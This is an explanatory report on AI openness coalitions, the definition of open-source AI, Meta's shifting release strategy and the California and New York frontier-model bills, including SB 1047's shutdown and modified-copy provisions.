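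Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, said participants should not have things "yanked" from them because somebody changed strategy. This benefits a country that builds public services on the model, but it is also what worried Seger and colleagues about open release. The group can remove a bad update from the next version of the base, but participants will still have the old one. Participants will also do much of the safety work on their own versions, so safeguards could vary a lot between countries.

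### What did the September 2026 milestone demonstrate?

Tapestry completed its first trials on 1 September 2026. They involved four sites: BharatGen (an Indian organisation that develops AI for the country's languages), Monash University in Australia, and two others in Sydney and Virginia. The sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, without sending each other their training data.

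The AI Alliance published the disappointing results along with the good ones. When the sites merged their weights half as often, with the total amount of training unchanged, the result was about a third worse. This is inconvenient for a project whose sites are linked by slow international connections, because merging more often means sending more data.

Uneven equipment caused another problem. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one and finished processing its data first, so it merged only a couple of updates from its partner. The two sites learned little from each other despite having a working connection. More encouragingly, when one site dropped off the network, the others kept training with the latest update they had.

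The project also tested whether training a model on culturally specific material would change its values. The model's answers to values surveys changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. A government that paid for such training might therefore see better survey scores while its citizens noticed little difference. This result may matter more than the technical problems, since cultural fit is one of the main reasons for a country to join.

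The trials showed that separate institutions could run the process across borders. Researchers had already trained models across continents using similar methods, but these institutions did it without a common employer or a single authority in charge. The trials were too small to show whether a consortium can produce a model as capable as those of the leading companies. The next stage, from September to November 2026, was to involve more sites. In late September, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UN General Assembly Week* (2026) announced wider collaboration and the completed milestone. The roadmap calls for a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026, followed by a frontier-scale effort no earlier than summer 2027 if the project has enough data, computing and money.

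### How do the 2023 promises compare with what exists?

The Alliance has done much of what it promised on evaluation. Its recent work includes CUBE, which packages tests for AI agents so that developers need to adapt each test only once, and GEO-Bench-2, a benchmark for models that analyse geographical data. It has also published guidance on testing business applications of AI. These tools are useful, but they mostly measure how well a system does its job and don't cover the dangerous abilities that the 2023 licensing proposals were about.

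Members have also produced open models and data. Aitomatic, Nguyen's company, led work on SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry. The Open Trusted Data Initiative is meant to help companies find data they can use while complying with laws such as the EU's AI Act. It is hard to know how much of this members would have done without the Alliance. The best-known open models the Alliance mentioned at its launch, including Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion, already existed, as did an IBM model built with NASA that Gil cited as an example. Tapestry more clearly needs an alliance, because no member could carry it out alone, but it has yet to produce a competitive model.

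The Alliance's June 2025 list of its main areas of work no longer included support for AI chips, but it had added AI agents. On education, the Alliance has partnered with the National AI Research Resource pilot, as the National Science Foundation had promised. The commitment of about $100 million for university research over five years, which Gil mentioned at the launch, came from IBM and not the Alliance.

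The founders set up governing boards after 18 months, which may have been later than they had hoped, and Meta's seats stayed empty for at least the boards' first nine months. The Alliance's policy work changed most. In 2023 the Alliance planned to educate policymakers about "precision regulation", which it did not define. By 2026 its trade association was asking companies to pay for "assertive" advocacy, with the largest contributors helping to choose the policy.

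## What counted as open, and whose interests did it serve?

Neither coalition said what a developer had to publish for a model to count as open. The Mozilla signatories wrote that people were still debating the word, and the AI Alliance left the definition to a working group. In 2023, people used "open" both for models that came with all their training data and for models that came with no data and a list of forbidden uses. This made it hard to tell how much a company that praised openness actually released.

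### The layers of a model

The Columbia Convening of February 2024 tried to describe in detail the ways a model can be open. Mark Surman, Yann LeCun and Stefano Maffulli, who then led the Open Source Initiative, helped write the resulting paper. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* divides a model into datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the text for pretraining, the examples for fine-tuning and the questions for testing. The code includes the programs that clean the data and train, test and run the model. The weights can include checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training, as well as the final version.

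Besides a model, a chatbot needs an interface, hidden instructions, filters and hardware, so a company can build a closed product on an open model. Documentation, safeguards and licences can apply to any of these parts.

People need different materials for different jobs. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines needs the weights and the code for running them. Someone tracing a model's prejudice to its source also needs the training text. Anyone checking a company's test scores needs the exact prompts, because differences in spacing or punctuation can change a language model's results.

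The framework sets no minimum. Surman defended this choice in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* in August 2026, after a computing journal published a version of the paper. He wants to treat openness as a gradient and give regulators a vocabulary for judging each case. That would help a legislator who needs to say exactly what a developer must publish. It is less useful against openwashing, which means calling a model open while withholding things that open models are normally expected to include. Someone accusing a company of openwashing has to decide what the company must release before it can call a model open.

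### Llama 2, Granite and OLMo

The table compares three families of language models: Meta's Llama 2 (2023), IBM's Granite 3.0 (2024) and the first OLMo models, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in February 2024.

| Layer | Llama 2 | Granite 3.0 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final versions | Final versions | Final versions and more than 500 checkpoints |
| Training code | No | Partly, including tools for preparing data | Yes |
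| Training data | No, only a general description | Sources listed, full dataset not published | Full datasets |
| Documentation | Long technical paper | Technical paper | Technical paper and training logs |
| Licence | Meta's own, with restrictions | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell what they download. Meta's licence for Llama 2 was more restrictive. Companies whose services already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model. The user threshold would not have affected most start-ups, but it let Meta withhold the model from its largest rivals.

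Despite its role in the Alliance, IBM was still offering its Granite language models through its own commercial platform in December 2023. It began publishing their weights in 2024 under a permissive licence, which it has kept since, including for the document-reading Granite models listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page in late 2026.

### The 2024 definition and the fight over data

The Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source software licences, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer has to provide three things:

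- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and say how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered the data. It must also list the data that others can get, free or for a fee, but it does not have to release every file.

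The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives two main reasons for not requiring developers to release training data. The first is legal. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to publish them, and copyright law in some countries permits training on a text but not redistributing it. With a good enough description of the data, a second hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The second reason is that people who want to change a finished model usually start from its weights, so they don't need the training data in the way a programmer needs source code.

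Bradley Kühn (2024) of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends software users' rights, objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the public could not reproduce a system without its training set. In his account, the Initiative had refused to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, which gave too much influence to companies that would profit from having their systems declared open source. He also questioned why novelists, painters and musicians had been absent when programmers decided how to treat data made from their work. He wanted the Initiative to call its definition a set of recommendations and wait, perhaps for a decade.

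OLMo's developers had already published their full datasets by then, so at least one system could have met a rule requiring publication. But much of that data came from web pages whose authors had never granted a free licence. Kühn tentatively favoured also requiring free licences for all the training data, but hardly any large language model would have met that requirement.

The Initiative's favourite example supports Kühn on one point. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes researchers who added new information to OLMo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They used the full dataset and the checkpoints, neither of which the definition always requires. In its answers, the Initiative is also stricter than the definition. It says developers "must" share data that can legally be copied and reshared, while the definition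 calls for a list of public data and where to find it.

Mozilla was among the first 20 or so organisations to endorse the Initiative's definition, according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024). Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, said in the Initiative's release announcement that the data requirement went further than many "ostensibly Open Source models" did (relayed in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*, 2024). Two of the definition's early critics, Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, still rejected the AI definition when FOSS Force (2025) asked them a year later.

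The compromise still excluded the best-known open models of 2023. When volunteers tested the definition, OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed. Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both. Staff from Meta and Mistral had signed the Mozilla statement.

### Sixteen releases, no data recipe

Two years later, the most prominent developers had not moved towards the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the "data recipe" the definition requires, so the gap was not unique to Meta.

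The finding covers prominent releases, not every release. In the introduction to the same report, Raffi Krikorian praises a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code. The explanatory note is confusing because the ten points it lists come from the Initiative's older definition for software, and none of them mentions training data.

Despite its title, the report uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it says otherwise. Mozilla states this plainly, so it would be unfair to accuse it of openwashing. But most of the report's good news on capability, price and popularity is about models that don't meet the definition Mozilla endorsed. A permissive licence isn't enough to meet it. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), notes that half of the ten most-used models in the report have an OSI-approved licence, but that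 this does not make them open-source AI.

### Did large laboratories stoke fear to shut out rivals?

In October 2023, LeCun accused the leaders of large laboratories of regulatory capture, and Andrew Ng made a similar charge in the Australian Financial Review. Ng said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were creating fear of human extinction to get burdensome laws passed.

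Such laws could well have helped the largest companies. If a licence application cost $3 million, it would add 3 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but 50 per cent to the roughly $6 million that Kapoor and colleagues estimated for the Llama 2 models. Altman had asked for a capability or compute threshold, which would protect small developers from this cost, but a developer that grew past the threshold would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor.

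Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's remarks. He wanted governments to start discussing the dangers of much more capable systems before those systems arrived. That is a reason to act early, but it gives little guidance on which rules to adopt. Hassabis was also one of the people accused, so his denial was unlikely to persuade Ng.

Geoffrey Hinton was a poor example of someone spreading fear for his employer's profit. As he pointed out on social media, he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat to human existence. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who shared the worry, had no large laboratory to protect either. Their sincerity shows that companies did not simply invent the fear, but companies may still have used it to ask for convenient rules.

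Altman's later conduct is also ambiguous evidence of his motives. By 2025 he was asking Congress for light regulation, which suggests he hadn't seen licensing as a way to keep rivals out. But he may have wanted licences when OpenAI was far ahead and lost interest once they seemed more likely to slow it down.

### Did "open" AI help the big companies?

Other critics were suspicious of the companies promoting open models. In August 2023, before either coalition existed, the researchers David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West published *Open (For Business)* with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. They accepted that the most open systems let people inspect, reuse and extend them, but argued that this alone would not create real competition, because few organisations could afford the computing power, data and labour needed to build a large model or serve it to millions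 of people.

Widder, West and Whittaker argued that openness can even strengthen a large company. Meta created PyTorch, the free software that much of the industry uses to build models. Outsiders who improve it do useful unpaid work for Meta, and what they build fits easily into Meta's own systems. They also argued that companies used the word "open" to influence policy, with some presenting open AI as good for innovation and democracy and others presenting it as a danger. Their criticism therefore covered both Meta, LeCun's employer, and the companies he had accused.

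Defenders of open models can reply that a start-up doesn't need to train a large model to benefit from one. It can adapt a published model for a small fraction of the cost and switch hosting companies if the price goes up. This gives it more bargaining power, although it still has to rent chips. The Columbia framework, which LeCun and Surman both helped write, concedes that openness does not necessarily solve the problem of concentrated power while hardware is so expensive.

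The market has also changed since 2023. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu trained a 744-billion-parameter model without any Nvidia chips. Open release evidently hasn't confined the field to the American companies that dominated it when Widder, West and Whittaker wrote. But several of the newcomers are large or well-funded, so their success is weaker evidence that small organisations can now train leading models.

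The charge that openness deflects regulation is harder to assess from the coalitions' words, because IBM and Surman used the same vocabulary but wanted different rules. IBM wanted rules on uses of AI, which would have left the developer of a general-purpose model with few duties. Surman wanted binding rules on models and had warned senators about companies that use openness as a facade.

### What the coalition members stood to gain

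**IBM** earns its money mainly from software, consulting and computing for businesses, and much less from selling access to a leading model. If good models are cheap and interchangeable, customers can spend more of their budget on putting them to use, a service IBM sells. Rules on how AI is used also suit IBM, because it sells software for tracking AI systems and complying with regulations.

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained how releasing Llama served Meta's interests. He wrote that Meta's business wasn't selling access to AI models, so the release didn't undercut its revenue, which comes from advertising. He also argued that an industry built around Llama would improve Meta's tools and make the company less dependent on a competitor's model.

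**Chip makers** sell more hardware when more organisations run their own models. AMD and Intel, both founding partners of the Alliance, had an extra reason to join, because Nvidia dominated the market and developers can adapt a model to run on other chips only if they have its weights. When Meta published a large model in October 2026, it included optimisations for AMD, Apple and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's.

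**Mozilla** is owned by a non-profit foundation, but it also has commercial interests. Several months before the 2023 statement, it had set up a company, Mozilla.ai, to build open AI products. In July 2026 Mozilla reported that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of the revenue, which is a problem for anyone hoping to make money from them. Its interests are mixed, though, because most of its income has long come from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox and keeps its own best models closed.

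None of this shows that the coalitions were wrong. Anyone can check whether open models lower costs for start-ups or help researchers, whoever makes the claim, and the calculation about licence fees gives the same result whether Ng or a civil servant does it. Even if Widder, West and Whittaker are right about Meta's motives, open weights are not necessarily bad policy.

A speaker's motive matters more when people have to take the speaker's word. In October 2026, for example, Meta announced that its new open model met the safety thresholds in Meta's own framework. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose lenient thresholds and easy tests. Outsiders can at least download the weights and run their own tests, though by then the release can't be undone.

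### Meta closes its models and opens them again

Meta was the leading corporate voice for openness in 2023, so its later conduct is a good test of how long a commercial interest in openness lasts. Zuckerberg was already hedging in July 2025, when he cited the risks of superintelligence and wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). That year Meta also paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI and rebuilt its AI division around Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2026) dates Meta's turn away from open models to this deal.

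On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It published neither the weights nor a paper on the design. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* called this a departure from Meta's earlier strategy and reported that the company planned a private preview for selected partners.

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta changed course again and released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model only five days earlier, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026).

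Zuckerberg explained the decision in a long essay. He warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported. LeCun had warned of much the same danger in 2023, but Meta had still closed Muse Spark in April. Zuckerberg also made requests of the government, arguing that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He defended distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Meta's Llama 2 licence had forbidden other companies to do that with its model.

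Meta kept its promise on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, so some will presumably have to pay or negotiate. Three days earlier, *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced Meta's most capable models, which Meta offered through its own paid service.

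### Why a company might open its second-best model

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, had described this pattern mathematically before Meta followed it. In their model, a developer has a model with performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it. Another company then improves it to α₁ for a particular use. If the developer keeps its model almost fully closed, it receives a share δ of the revenue and pays a running cost c. If it opens the model fully, it gives up that revenue and gains only indirect benefits such as reputation, worth ε per unit of performance. It also bears a cost for documentation and safety work that grows with α₀. With no regulation, its profits are approximately:

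closed: (δ − c) × α₀

open: ε × α₁ − α₀, where α₁ = α₀ + (1 − c)/2

With δ = 0.6, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.8, for example, a weak model (α₀ = 0.2) earns 0.10 if closed and 0.32 if open, because the other company's improvements matter a great deal. A strong model (α₀ = 1) earns 0.50 if closed and 0.16 if open. A developer that values a good reputation equally in both cases therefore opens the weak model and closes the strong one.

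Meta's record fits this fairly well. It published Llama 2 when OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly better, closed Muse Spark when it hoped to compete with the best models, and opened a version of it after building something stronger. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument also no longer applied, because Meta was now selling access to its models. But Qiu and colleagues leave out other possible explanations. Patience, an analyst at the consultancy Futurum, read the August release mainly as a way for Meta to get its software onto computers it doesn't make. Meta may also have wanted allies in Washington, or decided that the weights were safe to publish. One company's decisions aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

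### What users can rely on

When Meta made Muse Spark a closed model, a company that had built a product on a Llama model could keep using it under the existing licence, but could no longer expect a better free model the next year. An old model gradually becomes a worse choice as competitors adopt newer ones, and switching to another developer's model means adapting and testing the product again.

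*What “Open-Weight AI” Means* argues that Meta's departure did little damage because five other large developers were still publishing competitive models, mostly under permissive licences. Having several such developers is a better safeguard than any chief executive's promise, but it is weaker than it looks if they all face the same pressures. Every developer has more to gain from charging for access once its model is good enough to sell, so several could close their best models in the same year without coordinating.

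Users who need more certainty can look for developers whose funding does not depend on selling access. The Allen Institute for AI, which published OLMo, is a non-profit, and the Swiss consortium trained its model on public supercomputers. The AI Alliance's Tapestry project is meant to stop any participant from withdrawing the shared model from the others. But a government can cut a research budget as easily as a company can change its strategy, and none of these efforts has yet matched the best commercial models. A government or business that wants a lasting supply of open models would have to fund it, or contractually require developers to release their weights, code and data.

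## What did the coalitions do about frontier-model bills in California and New York?

Both coalitions objected to California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024. The bill came closer to becoming law than any earlier American proposal to regulate frontier models. Mozilla asked for changes and later for "alternatives", while the AI Alliance supported a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. California and New York have since passed milder laws, which require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but do not forbid them to publish a model.

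### Which models did SB 1047 cover?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses at the end of August, covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, had taken less than half that much computation, so the bill would have placed no obligations on Meta for it. Meyer and Tsang (2024), in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, noted that no publicly known model had yet reached the threshold.

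The cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. If prices halved, a training run of 10^26 operations that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and the bill would no longer cover the resulting model. It would then cover only models trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations.

Before training a covered model, the developer would have to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol without trade secrets or dangerous information. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or other unconventional weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would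 have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

The bill required no licence and let developers judge the risk themselves, but it forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If a violation did harm or created an imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for a later violation.

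### Shutdowns and modified copies

Many open developers had read early drafts as requiring a switch that could turn off every copy of a model, including those on other people's computers. Wiener said the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) rewrote the definition to make this clearer, and assured open-source users that their downloads would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The final text covered training runs, models and copies "controlled by" the developer.

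Meyer and Tsang thought the meaning of "control" might still be unclear once a developer had published a model. A copy on a stranger's laptop seems clearly outside the developer's control, but it would be harder to decide about a copy that a hosting company runs under a contract with the developer.

Modified copies were a more serious problem for open developers. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its new "developer", with duties of their own, only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Otherwise the original developer still had to take account of what the modified copy might do. For a covered model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would take about 12 trillion tokens:

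(3 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 1.2 × 10^13

The committee supported the bill but recognized this difficulty. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. An outsider could therefore change a model substantially while staying far below the threshold. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the model's safety under every change below the threshold, and proposed letting a state agency revise the thresholds from 2027.

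The final text also had a gap, probably a drafting slip. Read literally, its definition of a "covered model derivative" left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The developer would still have had to consider those copies, because it had to describe in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of later modification by any means, including the removal of safeguards.

Wiener was right about the shutdown duty, but the ban on releasing a dangerous model was a bigger obstacle to open release. It also covered harm from modified copies, even those the developer did not control.

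### The letter of 8 August 2024

Mozilla wrote to Wiener together with Hugging Face and EleutherAI. In the letter, which Mozilla (2024) published in full, the three organisations supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. They called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation". They did not ask legislators to reject the bill, but they wanted significant changes to its "fundamental structure" and made four objections:

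- **Vague standards.** Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The bill explained that this did not mean full or practical certainty, which left open what it did mean.
- **Burdens on developers.** A company that makes a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The three organisations thought it just as unreasonable to expect open developers to control their users, or to name tests that would prove every modified copy safe.
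- **Compute thresholds.** A new Frontier Model Division would have had wide freedom to decide which models the law covered from 2027. Start-ups and universities might soon pass the existing threshold.
- **The definition of open source.** The bill's definition left out models that developers published with legal or technical restrictions.

### How far did the amended bill answer them?

Wiener announced amendments a week later. Calvin describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

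The final bill replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Courts have long used reasonable care in negligence cases to mean the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill also listed factors for courts to consider, such as the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. These changes answered most of the complaint about vagueness. But no court had decided what reasonable care means for a product whose safeguards any user can remove, so the first open developer to be sued would have had little precedent to rely on.

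The amendments also reduced the burden on developers. Developers no longer had to name specific tests before training began, and penalties applied only after actual harm or an imminent threat. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning became permanent, so a start-up adapting an open model would usually have no duties. A developer was responsible for a harm only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" it. In Calvin's example, the developer of a safe model would not be liable if a criminal modified it but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch.

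This is close to the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. The bill exempted information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere but, unlike that test, did not exempt information available only from another covered model. If a closed covered model already gave some dangerous instructions, an open developer could not have used that exemption to excuse its own model for doing the same.

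The word-processor comparison was weak because a ransom note does far less harm than a mass-casualty event, and a word processor contributes almost nothing to the crime. The committee replied more generally that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that leading developers already claimed to follow. However, an open developer could not rely on filters or customer monitoring to show reasonable care, and it could not pass liability on to users through its licence because the bill voided such terms. The objection about burdens was therefore still partly valid after the amendments.

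The three organisations had overlooked some of the bill's existing provisions on thresholds. The June version required the agency to update the thresholds every year and did not let it change the $100 million condition, which few universities or start-ups could have met. The amendments then abolished the Frontier Model Division. An existing state agency would set the thresholds, subject to approval by a nine-member board with a seat for someone from the open-source community.

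The final bill did not define open source. A broader definition would not have helped anyone, because the bill did not exempt open models from its duties. The three organisations had also suggested working with the Open Source Initiative. This was an odd choice, because the Initiative's own definition of open-source AI, published two months later, excludes models with the kinds of legal restrictions that the letter proposed to allow.

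### A request for alternatives and a call for a veto

After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but warned that the bill would still harm open source and make AI "less safe — not more". Mozilla asked Newsom to consider this harm and "pursue alternatives". Mozilla didn't use the word "veto", but a governor can't rewrite a passed bill, so in practice Newsom could have followed the advice only by vetoing it.

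Mozilla criticised only one provision in detail, the board's oversight of compute thresholds. It complained that the bill had no statutory requirement to update them "as AI proves safe". This was only half right, because the final text required yearly updates and required the thresholds to apply to models posing a significant risk. However, it did not explicitly require the agency to consider proof that existing models were harmless, and the old threshold would stay in force if the agency did nothing. These are reasonable criticisms of the drafting, though they seem minor next to the problem of modified copies, which Mozilla did not mention this time.

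The AI Alliance (2024) was more direct, saying that a veto "would allow for a more balanced approach" and that SB 1047 would chill innovation, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones. The Alliance said it supported "thoughtful AI regulation", but it did not name a clause it wanted to change or say what a better bill would contain. It also said that its concerns from May remained, but did not discuss the August amendments. Between May and this statement, Hugging Face, a founding partner of the Alliance, had helped to write the much more specific letter to Wiener.

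### Why did Newsom veto the bill?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He said smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, without considering whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or using sensitive data.

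Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings resembles IBM's "precision regulation" and Andrew Ng's case for regulating applications. But Newsom did not mention open source, and he worried that the thresholds would miss dangerous small models, while Mozilla worried that they would come to include too many harmless ones. A law that met his objection might well cover small open models that SB 1047 did not.

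Newsom also did not reject rules on models in principle. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor had criticized the bill for going both too far and not far enough. Those two criticisms are compatible, since a compute threshold can cover a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. Wiener's stronger complaint was that Newsom's office had not raised these points while legislators could still change the text.

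Ng, who had signed the Mozilla statement, wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and added that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised.

### The Alliance's advice to California's experts

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The experts published a draft report in 2025 and invited comments. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the AI Alliance asked them to explain why the state needed any new AI rules, given that many existing laws already applied. It also wanted the report to recommend open-source development as a way to address some concerns about AI.

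The Alliance argued that the risk of a model depends on how people use it. Summarising a restaurant menu is harmless, but a bad summary of a patient's symptoms could hurt someone. The Alliance concluded that each company should handle the risks it is best placed to understand, and that developers should not have to "micromanage" what others do with their models.

The example works well for mistakes, because the hospital knows much more about its patients than the developer does. But like IBM's precision regulation, the approach has a gap for deliberate misuse, because it might leave nobody responsible for checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

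The final report emphasised transparency and reporting. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener then put the report's findings into a new bill, SB 53. The Alliance had therefore not persuaded the state to rely on existing law for model developers, but SB 53 was much less restrictive of open release than SB 1047.

### Would New York's bill have banned large open models?

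New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and covered some smaller models made by distilling a frontier model. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025, The Verge) quotes the bill's main prohibition, which barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage.

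The Alliance's trade association wrote to legislative leaders on 10 June that the bill would likely be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York (AI Alliance, 2025). It argued that open developers can't foresee or control what others do with a model, and that if they stopped releasing models in the state, start-ups there would have to pay for closed models or use outdated ones. It also called the compute threshold arbitrary, because small, efficient models were already competing with much larger ones.

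The rule applied only to models with an unreasonable risk of disaster, so "ban" was too strong a word. The bill might still have discouraged safe releases, since a company's lawyers could advise against publishing any model whose modified versions they couldn't assess. The Alliance's argument about liability was weaker. It said developers would be liable for scenarios they "cannot prevent", but earlier in the same letter it had acknowledged that their responsibility depended partly on what they could reasonably foresee and prevent. It had fairly complained there that the standard was untested in court.

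The Alliance also opposed the bill's transparency rules, dismissing the required safety protocol as "layers of busy work". In 2023, the Mozilla signatories had called for increasing public scrutiny and helping regulators monitor large AI systems. A published safety protocol would serve both aims, and it is one of the few duties that an open developer can meet as easily as a closed one.

In November, while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, the Alliance ran advertisements saying that the bill would "stifle job growth". Field put the cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and the possible audience at more than two million people. The Verge asked several of the Alliance's member universities, including New York University and Cornell, whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it provided no comment before publication. The universities' membership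 is therefore poor evidence that they opposed the bill.

Hochul proposed replacing the bill with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. Legislators won back some stricter provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill on 19 December with the understanding that legislators would amend it the following year, which they did.

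### What must open developers do now?

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The table compares it with the vetoed bill and with the RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
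| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown duty | Yes, for copies under the developer's control | No | No |
| Usual time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 30% of computing cost for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

Both laws apply to open models. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an early open-source critique of SB 1047, criticized the bill for not defining "deploy" or "release". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to others for purposes such as use, copying or modification, which includes publishing its weights.

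If Meta publishes the weights of a model above the threshold, SB 53 requires it to have a public framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time of release, Meta must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must follow its own framework, so if the framework rules out releasing models with a certain dangerous ability, releasing one would break the law. But Meta decides where to set that limit, so a lenient framework would satisfy the law as long as Meta described it honestly and followed it.

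Under SB 53, a smaller developer above the compute threshold has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and report critical safety incidents. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The AI Alliance's Tapestry project would probably count as a smaller developer if its members trained a model above the threshold, unless the law treated one of its richer partners as the developer.

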